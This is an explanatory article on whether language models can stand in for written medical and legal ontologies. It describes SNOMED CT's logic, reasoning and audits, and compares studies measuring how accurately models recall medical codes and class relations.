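# Can a language model stand in for a legal or medical ontology that nobody has written down and checked?

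## What an ontology is and what it would mean for a model to contain one

In computer science, an ontology describes the kinds of things in a field, how they relate to one another and what rules they obey, in a formal language that a program can reason over. Gruber's encyclopedia entry *Ontology* (2009) lists the usual parts as classes, attributes and relationships, with constraints that keep their use logically consistent. Specialists in medicine and law have written ontologies by hand for decades. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now answer medical and legal questions without one, and some people conclude that nobody needs to write one any more. That conclusion assumes that a trained model already contains what the ontology would have spelled out.

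### A small ontology

Take three classes: bacterial pneumonia, pneumonia and lung disease. An is-a relation holds between a class and a broader class that contains all its members (another word for it is subsumption). Two statements of this kind make a very small ontology:

- Every bacterial pneumonia is a pneumonia.
- Every pneumonia is a lung disease.

Each is an axiom, a single formal statement in the ontology. Nobody has written down that every bacterial pneumonia is a lung disease, but it must be true if the two axioms are true, so it is an entailment of the ontology. A reasoner is a program that computes entailments and finds contradictions.

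"Must be true" has an exact meaning in description logic, the family of logics behind the web standard for ontologies. An interpretation assigns a set of things to every class, and the axiom C ⊑ D, read "every C is a D", holds in an interpretation if the set for C lies inside the set for D. *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023) gives the standard definitions of consistency and entailment. An ontology is consistent if at least one interpretation makes all its axioms true, and it entails a statement if the statement is true in every such interpretation. For example, if the bacterial pneumonias lie inside the pneumonias, and the pneumonias inside the lung diseases, then the bacterial pneumonias lie inside the lung diseases. A program can infer this without medical knowledge because it follows whatever the sets are.

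A reasoner finds contradictions in the same way. *Evontree* (2025), a paper on improving language models with ontology rules, describes the simplest case, in which a chain of is-a relations entails that A is a subclass of C while the ontology also states that it is not. If an editor adds to the small example that no bacterial pneumonia is a lung disease, all three axioms can be true only if there are no bacterial pneumonias, and recording a single patient with the disease would make the ontology inconsistent. A reasoner will find such a clash even in SNOMED CT, a medical ontology too large for anyone to reread after each edit. It cannot detect a false axiom that is consistent with all the others, such as "Every pneumonia is a heart disease."

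In law, a written ontology has to include rules as well as classes. A statute defines kinds of people and things, but much of it sets out who may or must do what, under which conditions and by when. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) works through a Danish guideline on supplementary grants for students with disabilities. Two subsections say that the agency may ask an applicant for more information and must then set a deadline. The applicant may ask for an extension. If the applicant neither asks for one nor replies, the agency decides based on the information it has, which often means rejection. The formal version is a graph in which each step is a node and the links between nodes represent the rules. For example, once the agency asks for medical information, it can and must set a deadline. If the applicant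 requests an extension, the case manager must decide on the deadline again, and may keep the same date. A program can run this graph and report at any point what the applicant may do and what the agency must still do. Researchers have also written British nationality law as a logic program.

### How knowledge gets into a model's weights

During training, a program has a language model predict the next word over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Everything the model has learned is in those weights, and nobody writes axioms for it.

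Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe this as lossy compression and observed it in small models trained on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued while they developed circuits for looking things up, and they learned which birthplace belonged to which person only after the plateau. Once the circuits are in place, early layers assemble the name, middle layers work rather like a table that returns what goes with that name, and a late layer picks out the requested attribute. Two results from the same experiments matter for using weights as a reference work. The models began to give overconfident answers about people they had never seen as soon as they learned about any individuals, and later training on new people quickly corrupted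 what they had stored about the old ones.

A model can also store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. That is about 675 megabytes for the largest model they trained, which has 1.5 billion weights.

The idea that such a store could replace a hand-built one goes back at least to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They turned facts into sentences with a gap ("Dante was born in ...") and counted a fact as known if the model's top guess filled the gap correctly. The method's appeal was that nobody had to design a schema or label any data. BERT-large, the best model they tried, got 32.3% of facts right across 41 relations, close to the 33.8% that a conventional system for extracting facts from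 text got with generous help in matching names. BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities, but 24.3% on many-to-many relations. One test item, an is-a relation, asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of. The model ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and the expected "dog" third. Petroni and colleagues concluded that models trained on more and more text might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

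Models have improved a great deal since then, and their answers now reflect classes, relations and rules that cover most of medicine and law. Together these can be called an implicit ontology, which is not written down anywhere.

### Four things "the model contains the ontology" could mean

The weakest claim is that the model can recall the right names and identifiers, such as the code for bacterial pneumonia in a hospital's coding system. But a model can store a fact without being able to recall it reliably. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in response to at least one of two prompts built from the original passage, and as known only if the model correctly answered four differently phrased questions, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5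 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", which means generating intermediate steps before the answer. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Models had the most difficulty with rare facts. Wikipedia is also about the easiest source to test models on, because developers make sure to train on it.

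Identifiers also have to be exactly right, because a clinical code with one wrong digit refers to another disease or to none. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of adding facts to small models. After training on one repeated statement of each fact, the models scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because their answers were often only approximately right. Training on varied restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3–4 points. Clinical codes tend to appear in one fixed form, which is closer to the first kind of training.

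A stronger claim is that the model gets the relations right. However the question is worded, it would place bacterial pneumonia under pneumonia, and pneumonia under lung disease. There is some evidence of hierarchical structure inside models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear transformation can recover a concept's parent class from the inner layers of four models, with accuracy between roughly 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the model and the domain. In some cases, though, the hierarchy was present in the layers but the extracted features had little causal effect on the next word.

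Consistency across questions looks worse. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts through the training of two open models and asked for each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept one copy of each fact, then a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had already mastered. In about half of the testable cases (47.9% for the smaller model, 50.3% for the larger), the model could not retrieve the fact in the other format when expected. In a second experiment, on four other models, they found small groups of components specific to one fact in one format. In one set of facts, disabling these components cut accuracy on that pairing by 29–89% and changed the results for other formats and other facts by at most 8%. The models had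 7 to 32 billion weights and the facts were of the kind found in lists of capitals and company headquarters, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier systems. An ontology, by contrast, has one entry for each axiom, and every query that depends on the axiom uses that entry.

A model might also recite the Danish guideline perfectly and still misapply it to a new case, such as an applicant who asked for an extension, received the same deadline back and sent the medical letter three days late. Applying a rule involves matching a messy account of events to the rule's terms and then computing what follows. A rule program does only the computing, and does it the same way every time. A person or another system has to decide whether this letter counts as "additional medical information". Language models are at their best with the messy account, so a comparison that gives both the model and the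 program tidy inputs tests only the computing, where the program has the advantage.

The last and strongest claim is that someone can show the knowledge to be complete, consistent and current. It differs from the other three because it concerns what people can establish about the knowledge, not how good the answers are. A model could in principle answer every question correctly without anyone being able to show that it does. Writing an ontology down does not establish these properties by itself either. A reasoner can establish consistency, and a record of edits can establish which version of a statute the rules reflect, but completeness can only be judged against a list of what ought to be there. People cannot read a model's weights as a list. They can question the model, but the results on question formats suggest that a pass in one format gives limited assurance about another.

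### Why people want to stop building by hand

The oldest complaint about ontologies is that they take too long to write. Experts have the knowledge, but drawing it out of them and writing it in a formal language, one axiom at a time, is slow. Researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Chalkidis and colleagues, who favour written rules, accept that it kept legal programs of this kind from scaling. They add that the programs were often brittle, meaning that they broke down on ambiguous input or unforeseen cases.

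Cyc is the extreme example. Its maker, Doug Lenat, set out in the 1980s to fix the brittleness of other programs by writing down the common sense they lacked. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, estimate that this took four decades and 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. A Cyc ontologist would read a sentence about a horse being led into a barn "while its head was still wet", notice that every reader takes the head to be the horse's, and ask what a machine would have to know to do the same. It would need to know that animals have heads but barns don't, and that a horse has one head, which it shares with no other horse and keeps for life. The ontologist then had to express each of these facts in logic at the right level of generality, with room for exceptions. Larger teams mostly got less done in total. The logic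 was so expressive that Cyc's general-purpose theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the company eventually switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Outside Cycorp the reception was lukewarm, according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), possibly because the system was closed.

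More labour would not be enough to formalise the law, because many legal duties are standards, such as "drive reasonably", rather than rules, such as "do not exceed 60 miles per hour". Nay (2023) argues in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that no list of rules can cover every situation and that even simple rules are hard to code. He cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits, and their programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations for the same driving data. Courts give standards their content through thousands of decisions, and a model can learn from the text of those decisions without anyone formalising them.

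Nay tested the idea on fiduciary duty, such as a financial adviser's obligation to act in a client's interest. He started with more than 18,000 US court opinions and had a language model break a selection of them down into situations, actions and the court's view of each action, which left just over 500 usable opinions. Models then had to predict the court's view from the situation and the action. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor and 27% for a small model from 2020. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

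The trend is more convincing than the test. GPT-3.5 generated the answer key and then got the top score on it, and Nay called the results provisional, with a review by paralegals still under way. The wording can also reveal the answer. In Nay's worked example, one of the actions is that a bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the label is negative. Anyone who knows what "failed" means could get that right without having heard of fiduciary duty. Today's models are much stronger than any of those tested, so the low scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The experiment cannot show how well a model separates a breach from a permissible decision when the description doesn't hint at the answer.

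### Why others want the knowledge in writing

Lenat and Marcus defend the opposite view, that a system nobody can inspect should not be trusted where errors have serious consequences. Lenat had a stake in Cyc, but the argument does not depend on Cyc's success. They want a system to be able to give reasons for its answer, and reasons for those reasons, down to premises whose source a person can look up. Their example is whether a parent watching a daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc-style reasoning supposes that the parent is not smiling, then combines axioms (a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of those we love make us happy, happy people smile) until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps is the explanation. If the answer is wrong, one of the premises is at fault, and an editor can find and fix it.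 Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because "people love their children" is true only by default.

They also point to failures of 2023 models, including invented court cases that led judges to sanction some American lawyers. This argument weakens as models improve, but the one about inspection does not, or at least not in the same way, because a doctor or judge still cannot tell which of the answers are wrong. Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a municipality or case worker cannot reasonably take responsibility for a chatbot's decision without a valid legal reason for it. Experts cannot fully trace their own judgements either, which is the usual reply, but public agencies generally have to give reasons that someone else can contest.

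The two camps are partly arguing about different senses of "contains". Nay's evidence concerns application, and even a score of 99% on his test would not satisfy the demand for inspection. But an auditable chain of reasoning doesn't help with a case for which nobody has written the axioms. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two approaches, with language models proposing axioms and a reasoner checking what the models assert.

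People who want AI systems to follow the law face the same choice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists "probabilistic specifications" and "formal guarantees" as alternative levels of assurance, and a formal guarantee requires a formal statement of the law.

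## SNOMED CT: a medical ontology written by hand and checked by machine

SNOMED CT is the largest medical ontology that people have written by hand and a reasoner can check. It covers diseases, symptoms, procedures, body structures, organisms and drugs. Health services in over 80 countries use it to code patient records. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) counts more than 378,000 classes (usually called "concepts" in SNOMED), 1.39 million names and synonyms, and 1.33 million relationships in the international edition of December 2025. If one doctor picks "heart attack" from a menu and another picks "myocardial infarction", both record class 22298006, so a program can find both patients later.

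### Who writes it and what it costs

The College of American Pathologists published the first ancestor of SNOMED CT, a nomenclature of pathology, in 1965 and expanded it into a nomenclature of medicine ten years later. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* traces the later versions up to 2002, when a merger with the British National Health Service's Clinical Terms Version 3 produced the first SNOMED CT. Clinical Terms Version 3 grew out of the Read Codes, which general practitioners used.

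The total cost of SNOMED CT is hard to establish, but some payments are public. In 2003 the College and the US National Library of Medicine signed a five-year national licence worth $32.4 million (Digital Health, *US SNOMED Licence Raises Questions Over NHS Deal*, 2003). In 2007 a new non-profit organisation with nine founding countries, now called SNOMED International, bought the rights for $7.8 million. *Transition of SNOMED CT to the New International Organization* (Humphreys and Auld, 2007) puts the US membership fee for that year at $5.5 million, with other countries' fees scaled to national income.

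By 2023 the organisation had 48 members. SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report* shows income of $13.2 million and running costs of $13.8 million, or roughly $37 per class per year. This is a small sum for something so many health services rely on, but it excludes the staff of the national centres and the decades of writing before 2007.

### Editions and identifiers

SNOMED International publishes a new international edition every month. The National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), has the November 2026 version, released on 30 October, and the year's earlier versions. Each has a checksum so that users can confirm they have the right file. A hospital can therefore state which version its queries used, and a program can list every difference between that version and the next. Member countries can add their own classes in an extension. The US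 edition of September 2026 contained 286 new ones, according to the National Library of Medicine (2026).

A program can check the structure of the identifiers. For example, 21501000087109 is a Canadian class for a CT scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine with contrast. The last digit, 9, is a check digit, which a program can recompute from the other digits. The two digits before it, 10, mark the entry as a class from an extension (a class in the international edition has 00), and the seven before those, 1000087, identify the Canadian publisher. The remaining digits, 2150, are the number of the class itself. None of the digits has a medical meaning, so editors can move a class in the hierarchy without renumbering it.

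The check-digit formula catches any error in one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. But about one random number in ten passes, so a program that gets a code from a language model still has to look the code up.

### How bacterial pneumonia gets its place

The editors can define a class by its conditions and let a reasoner work out where it belongs, instead of writing every is-a relation by hand. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) gives the example of "disorder of endocrine system", which is equivalent to a disease whose finding site is a structure of the endocrine system.

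Pneumonia can be defined in a similar way. The following axioms use a simplified form of SNOMED's style of definition. The symbol ≡ means that both sides have the same members, ⊓ means "and", and ∃site.LungStructure means "has a site that is a lung structure". Morphology is the change in the tissue, which in pneumonia is inflammation with consolidation (the air spaces fill up).

1. Pneumonia ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃site.LungStructure ⊓ ∃morphology.ConsolidatingInflammation
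2. BacterialPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃cause.Bacterium
3. InflammatoryLungDisease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃site.LungStructure ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation
4. ConsolidatingInflammation ⊑ Inflammation

No axiom mentions both bacterial pneumonia and inflammatory lung disease. The reasoner connects them as follows:

- Axiom 2 makes every bacterial pneumonia a pneumonia.
- Axiom 1 makes every pneumonia a disease with a site in the lung and a consolidating inflammation, so the same holds for every bacterial pneumonia.
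- By axiom 4, a consolidating inflammation is an inflammation. Every bacterial pneumonia therefore has a morphology that is an inflammation.
- Axiom 3 works in both directions: any disease that has a site in the lung and involves inflammation is an inflammatory lung disease. Bacterial pneumonia meets all the conditions, so the reasoner adds BacterialPneumonia ⊑ InflammatoryLungDisease.

In the standard terms, which Lee and colleagues use, an author writes the stated relationships and the reasoner derives the inferred ones. Computing all the inferred is-a relations of an ontology is called classification. If an editor later defines a class for bacterial lung disease, the next classification will put bacterial pneumonia under it without anyone editing the entry for pneumonia.

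The real definitions also put attributes into groups, which tie each morphology to its own site. Without groups, a disease that combines inflammation of the liver with a tumour of the lung would satisfy axiom 3, because it has a site in the lung and a morphology that is an inflammation.

The last step would fail if axiom 3 gave only necessary conditions. SNOMED CT has many classes with only necessary conditions, called primitive classes. For example, every common cold is caused by a virus, but no set of conditions in the ontology is enough to make a disease a common cold. A reasoner can infer what follows from having a cold, but it cannot infer from a new class's attributes that the class is a kind of cold, so an editor has to add that link.

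### Why the reasoning runs in polynomial time

SNOMED CT stays within EL++, a description logic whose designers limited what it can express to make reasoning faster. Its definitions can use "and" and "has some" but cannot use "or", "not" or "has only".

A reasoner for EL++ first breaks long definitions into short axioms by giving names to the intermediate parts. The ontology grows only in proportion to its original size. The reasoner then applies a handful of rules over and over, of which these are the main ones:

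- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, add A ⊑ C.
- If A ⊑ B and A ⊑ C, and B ⊓ C ⊑ D, add A ⊑ D.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ ∃r.C, add A ⊑ ∃r.C.
- If A ⊑ ∃r.B, B ⊑ C and ∃r.C ⊑ D, add A ⊑ D.

These four are enough for the pneumonia example. The rest deal with such things as chains of relations and classes that exclude each other.

The process ends quickly because the rules can add only a limited number of statements. With n class names and m relations such as site or cause, there are at most n² statements of the form A ⊑ B and mn² of the form A ⊑ ∃r.B. The rules never delete a statement or make a guess that the reasoner might have to take back, so the process stops after at most n² + mn² additions. Finding each addition also takes polynomial time. In practice the reasoner stays far below this limit, because most classes have few others above them. Even acute appendicitis, whose position in the hierarchy is unusually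 tangled, has had 36 classes above it.

Allowing "or" would change this. With an axiom that every case of some disease is caused by a bacterium or a virus, a reasoner might have to work through both possibilities, and twenty such independent choices give about a million combinations. Complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time procedure exists for the standard description logic with unrestricted "or" and "not".

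Users can check the result themselves with a public toolkit that converts the release files to the web standard for ontologies and classifies them. SNOMED International links to the toolkit in its release notes, *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026).

### Consistent is not the same as true

If an editor types "Virus" instead of "Bacterium" in axiom 2, the reasoner will place bacterial pneumonia under viral diseases. It won't report an error, because nothing contradicts the axiom. Even adding an axiom that no bacterium is a virus would not produce an error, because a disease can have two causes.

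A reasoner can find a contradiction only where some axiom rules something out. EL++ can state that two classes share no members, but SNOMED CT makes little or no use of this, so a reasoner seldom finds contradictions in it. The reasoner mostly gives an editor a list of consequences. Some are useful warnings, such as two classes that turn out to be equivalent and may be duplicates, or a disease with a strange new parent class, though it takes a person who knows medicine to notice that the parent is strange.

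Other programs check the form of what people write. SNOMED International tests its release files with over 200 scripts. It also has a machine-readable concept model that specifies which attributes each kind of class can have. The same model applies when users combine existing classes to record something that has no class of its own, such as a third-degree burn of the left index finger from hot water. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that checks these combinations for nine categories of error, including attributes that are not valid in the domain. The mistaken virus would pass this kind of check too, since a virus is a valid value for a cause.

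### What auditors have found

The best-known audit is still *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, by Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011). They wanted to use the SNOMED CT hierarchies in two practical projects, so they took a published list of common diagnoses and examined where the reasoner had put each one. When a position looked wrong, they traced it to the axiom or pattern responsible, changed that, reran the reasoner and checked that the change had only the intended effects.

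Rector and colleagues found major problems in some of the most important diagnoses. The hierarchy did not place myocardial infarction under ischaemic heart disease, although a heart attack is a typical example of it. It classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on the hierarchies in their applications without significant changes. They called the study a preliminary "experiment of opportunity", so it provides no error rate for the whole ontology, and SNOMED International has had fifteen years to make corrections. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* lists two direct parents for diabetes, disorder of glucose metabolism and disorder of endocrine system. Neither refers to the abdomen, though a class further up still might.

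The diabetes example shows how sensible-looking axioms can produce a silly result. Diabetes involves the pancreas, and the pancreas is in the abdomen. Given the rule that any disease of an abdominal organ is a disease of the abdomen, a reasoner will validly conclude that diabetes is a disease of the abdomen.

Anatomy is particularly prone to this because SNOMED CT has traditionally used is-a relations in place of some part-of relations. A lobe of the lung is not a lung, but it is a "lung structure" if that class covers the lung and all its parts. A reasoner can then recognise a disease of the lobe as a lung disease. This works only if each such class covers exactly the right parts. In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) compared SNOMED CT with DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology of very broad classes, and listed the mixing of is-a with part-of among SNOMED CT's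 most important errors. They judged that the errors they found impeded formal reasoning. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* now counts one structure as part of another only if, in normal anatomy, the whole of the first lies inside the second. An artery in the foot is therefore not part of the abdomen, whichever larger vessel supplies its blood.

These errors matter outside the ontology because researchers and hospitals use the hierarchy to find patients. A search for everyone with ischaemic heart disease usually includes all the classes below it. If myocardial infarction isn't among them, the search misses patients whose records contain only the code for myocardial infarction. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* examined the problem on real patient records. Searches miss relevant patients when is-a relations are missing, and return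 irrelevant ones when the relations are wrong.

In many cases, Rector and colleagues could not find and correct the root cause of an error without a reasoner, and they did not attribute the errors to the logic. One correction would usually repair similar errors elsewhere in SNOMED CT. Their study took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team with good tools could thoroughly check the whole list of common diagnoses in under two years.

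Auditors have also looked for errors without reading every entry. *Large-scale, Exhaustive Lattice-based Structural Auditing of SNOMED CT* (Zhang and Bodenreider, 2009) checks whether each of SNOMED CT's 19 top-level hierarchies forms a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a single most specific class above them both. If a pair has more than one such class, a class or link may be missing from the hierarchy. Between 0 and 1.66% of pairs failed this test, depending on the hierarchy. A failed test doesn't prove there is an error, and a false axiom can leave the hierarchy's structure unchanged.

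Class names can also point to errors, though a reasoner doesn't use them. *Dissimilarities in the Logical Modeling of Apparently Similar Concepts in SNOMED CT* examined 60 random sets of similarly named procedures for differences in parents, attributes and grouping, on the premise that procedures with similar names should have similar definitions. A more recent automated search of clinical findings and procedures in the March 2022 US edition found 52 suspect is-a relations, and an expert confirmed that 41 were errors.

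The newest audit appears in a paper by Lee and colleagues, published in October 2026. Dennis Lee, who has over ten years of experience with SNOMED CT extensions, manually reviewed 58 classes for CT scans in the May 2025 Canadian edition, along with their 174 descriptions and 495 relationships. He found at least one potential problem in 38 of the classes. The most common problem in the classes themselves was the wrong definition status. In 28 cases, editors had marked a class as primitive although its attributes fully described the scan. A reasoner cannot use such a class the way it used inflammatory lung disease in the pneumonia example. Eleven classes lacked an attribute, and nine lacked an is-a relation.

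The Canadian scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine illustrates these gaps. Its name includes "with contrast", but three of its four groups of attributes don't include a contrast medium. One of its parents is the scan of the abdomen, pelvis and spine, although the ontology has a more specific class for that scan with contrast.

Lee recorded no relationship as incorrect. Almost all the problems were missing or inconsistent information, which a reasoner cannot detect because leaving axioms out of a consistent ontology doesn't make it inconsistent. The sample is small and covers only new classes from one country, and one person did the search, so the 38 out of 58 can't be generalised to SNOMED CT as a whole. Classifying the problems also involves judgement, and when all three authors independently categorised ten of them, they agreed on six.

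### What SNOMED CT does not cover

Even an error-free ontology can lack information a doctor needs. SNOMED CT has classes for amoxicillin, penicillin allergy and bacterial pneumonia, but it contains no axiom about which antibiotic to give a patient whose record lists all three. Treatment guidance needs conditions, exceptions, doses and an order of steps. Developers of decision-support systems write those rules separately and use SNOMED CT codes to identify the diseases and drugs in them.

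The logic itself cannot express a great deal of ordinary medical knowledge. Pneumonia usually causes a fever, but EL++ has no way to write "usually", and the axiom "every pneumonia involves a fever" would be false because some patients have none. Much of diagnosis depends on such knowledge, and a language model learns a good deal of it from medical text.

Projects that apply SNOMED CT to new tasks also run into missing links. *SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, needed links between classes that strict entailment did not provide. Its developers searched for SNOMED CT classes with descriptions close to facts they had extracted from patient records, and collected the useful links in a layer that they could verify once and reuse. They kept this layer separate from the entailments because its links allow the system to consider a match but do not establish that something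 must be true. Adding the links to the ontology as is-a relations would have been simpler, but would have produced more errors of the kind that Rector and colleagues found.

### How errors get corrected

Users can report an error or ask for a new class through SNOMED International's Content Request System. Its editors also review whole areas of the ontology. For the July 2026 edition, SNOMED International revised the names of more than 100 classes with ethanol as a cause and added about 400 chromosome structures. It also withdrew eleven findings that a patient is "awaiting" a procedure, because waiting for a procedure is an administrative matter, which the international edition does not cover.

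When the editors withdraw a class, they mark it as inactive, normally give a reason, and keep its identifier in the files so that people can still interpret old records. Lee and colleagues' figures add up to about 144,000 withdrawn classes by December 2025. The most common reasons were that a class duplicated another (38,888) or was ambiguous (32,800). Only 2,545 had the label "erroneous", which applies only to technical errors.

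Editors do not always correct an error soon after finding it. The release notes list under "Known Issues" the problems whose cause the editors understand and whose solution they have agreed on but not yet implemented. Sometimes they have run out of time in the monthly cycle, or a late change might destabilise the release. A correction near the top of the hierarchy can move thousands of classes below it and change the results of every query that relies on them.

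SNOMED CT also gives no reasons for withdrawing relationships, though it does for classes and descriptions. Those missing reasons would be the most useful part of the correction record for judging the axioms. Anyone comparing two editions can see that an is-a relation has disappeared, but not whether the editors found it medically false, found it redundant or merely reorganised that part of the hierarchy.

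## Medical codes and class relations recalled from memory

The simplest way to test how much of a medical ontology a model has retained is to give it the name of a class and ask for the code. A program can mark the answers, so researchers can test tens of thousands of classes. Testing whether the model has also retained the relations between classes is harder, partly because the answer key is less certain.

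### Asking for a code by name

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on four collections of codes. Two are biological ontologies: the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, and Uberon, which covers the anatomy of many animal species. The others are ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and a sample of 30,000 entries from Wikidata, a general-purpose knowledge base. The models were given no examples and could not look anything up. Given "kidney development", a model had to answer exactly GO:0001822. The digits have nothing to do with kidneys, so a model could only do this if the pair was in its training data.

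The table gives the percentage of codes that each model got right.

| Collection | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Uberon | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wikidata | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 answered correctly for over a third of the classes in ICD-10 and almost none in Uberon. To find out why, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web documents in which a class's name appears together with its code, for all four collections. They then sorted the classes of ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology into 50 groups, from rarest to most common, and compared the groups' average accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10, where 1 would mean that accuracy rises from each group to the next. Averaging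 hides the differences between classes within a group, so frequency predicts a single answer less well than it predicts a group's average.

Bombieri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly pick up codes from other texts that mention them, rather than from the ontology's own files. Those files have an entry for every class, so a model that had learned from them would know obscure classes about as well as famous ones. The researchers also repeated their questions in other languages and with more randomness in the model's choice of words. The answers stayed the same more often for classes that are common on the web, and those answers were also more accurate. Stable answers could therefore be a rough sign that a model has memorised a code, even where there is no answer key.

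Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. They collected the 27,320 different billing codes that the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York had used in a year, gave the models each code's official description and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, getting 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM codes right, 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of the CPT codes. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM are the older and newer American versions of the disease classification, and CPT covers procedures.

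These percentages give a code that the hospital used once the same weight as one it used 100,000 times. Soroush and colleagues also sampled 200 codes from each system, with common codes more likely to be picked. GPT-4 got 78.5%, 75.5% and 83.5% of these right. A hospital would therefore see far fewer errors in daily use than the first percentages suggest, but the errors would disproportionately affect patients with uncommon conditions.

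Most of the wrong codes were real codes for something else. Invented codes made up 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong answers in ICD-10-CM and 2.9% in ICD-9-CM, so a program that checks whether a code exists would have missed more than 80% of the errors. The most common wrong procedure code for nearly every model was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. The researchers found no pattern that explained this.

All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4's score on ICD-10-CM rose from 27.5% to 33.9% between its March and November 2023 versions.

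### Coding real hospital notes

In practice, a model has to recognise a class from what a doctor has written, as a human coder does, rather than from the class's official description. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They used 272 discharge summaries, the reports that a hospital writes when a patient leaves, and set aside 68 for testing. The answer key for those 68 assigns a SNOMED CT code to each of 24,087 phrases. Many of the classes are rare. Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, analysed an earlier set of labels for the same summaries and found that more than half of the classes in the other 204 appear in only one summary.

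Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each did the task in four settings:

- Whole note: the model finds every medical phrase, gives its exact character positions and supplies the code.
- Quoted phrases: the model does the same but quotes each phrase instead of counting characters.
- Marked phrases: the researchers supply the phrases, and the model only has to supply the codes.
- Retrieval: the model quotes the phrases, a program looks up five candidate classes for each, and the model picks one.

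In the table, an invented code is one that does not exist in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT. Precision is the share of the model's answers that match the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's entries that the model found. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Model | Invented, of all outputs | Invented, of distinct codes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note | GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
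| | Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8 | 55.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Quoted phrases | GPT-5.2 | 13.6 | 28.3 | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 68.5 | 55.3 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 72.2 | 31.8 |
| Marked phrases | GPT-5.2 | 14.3 | 38.2 | – | – |
| | Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 34.5 | – | – |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 52.5 | – | – |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 15.6 | 23.3 |
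| | Opus 4.6 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 20.4 | 25.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 25.2 |

The Claude models have very low precision on whole notes mostly because they have trouble counting characters. Their precision rises to around 70% when they can quote the phrases instead.

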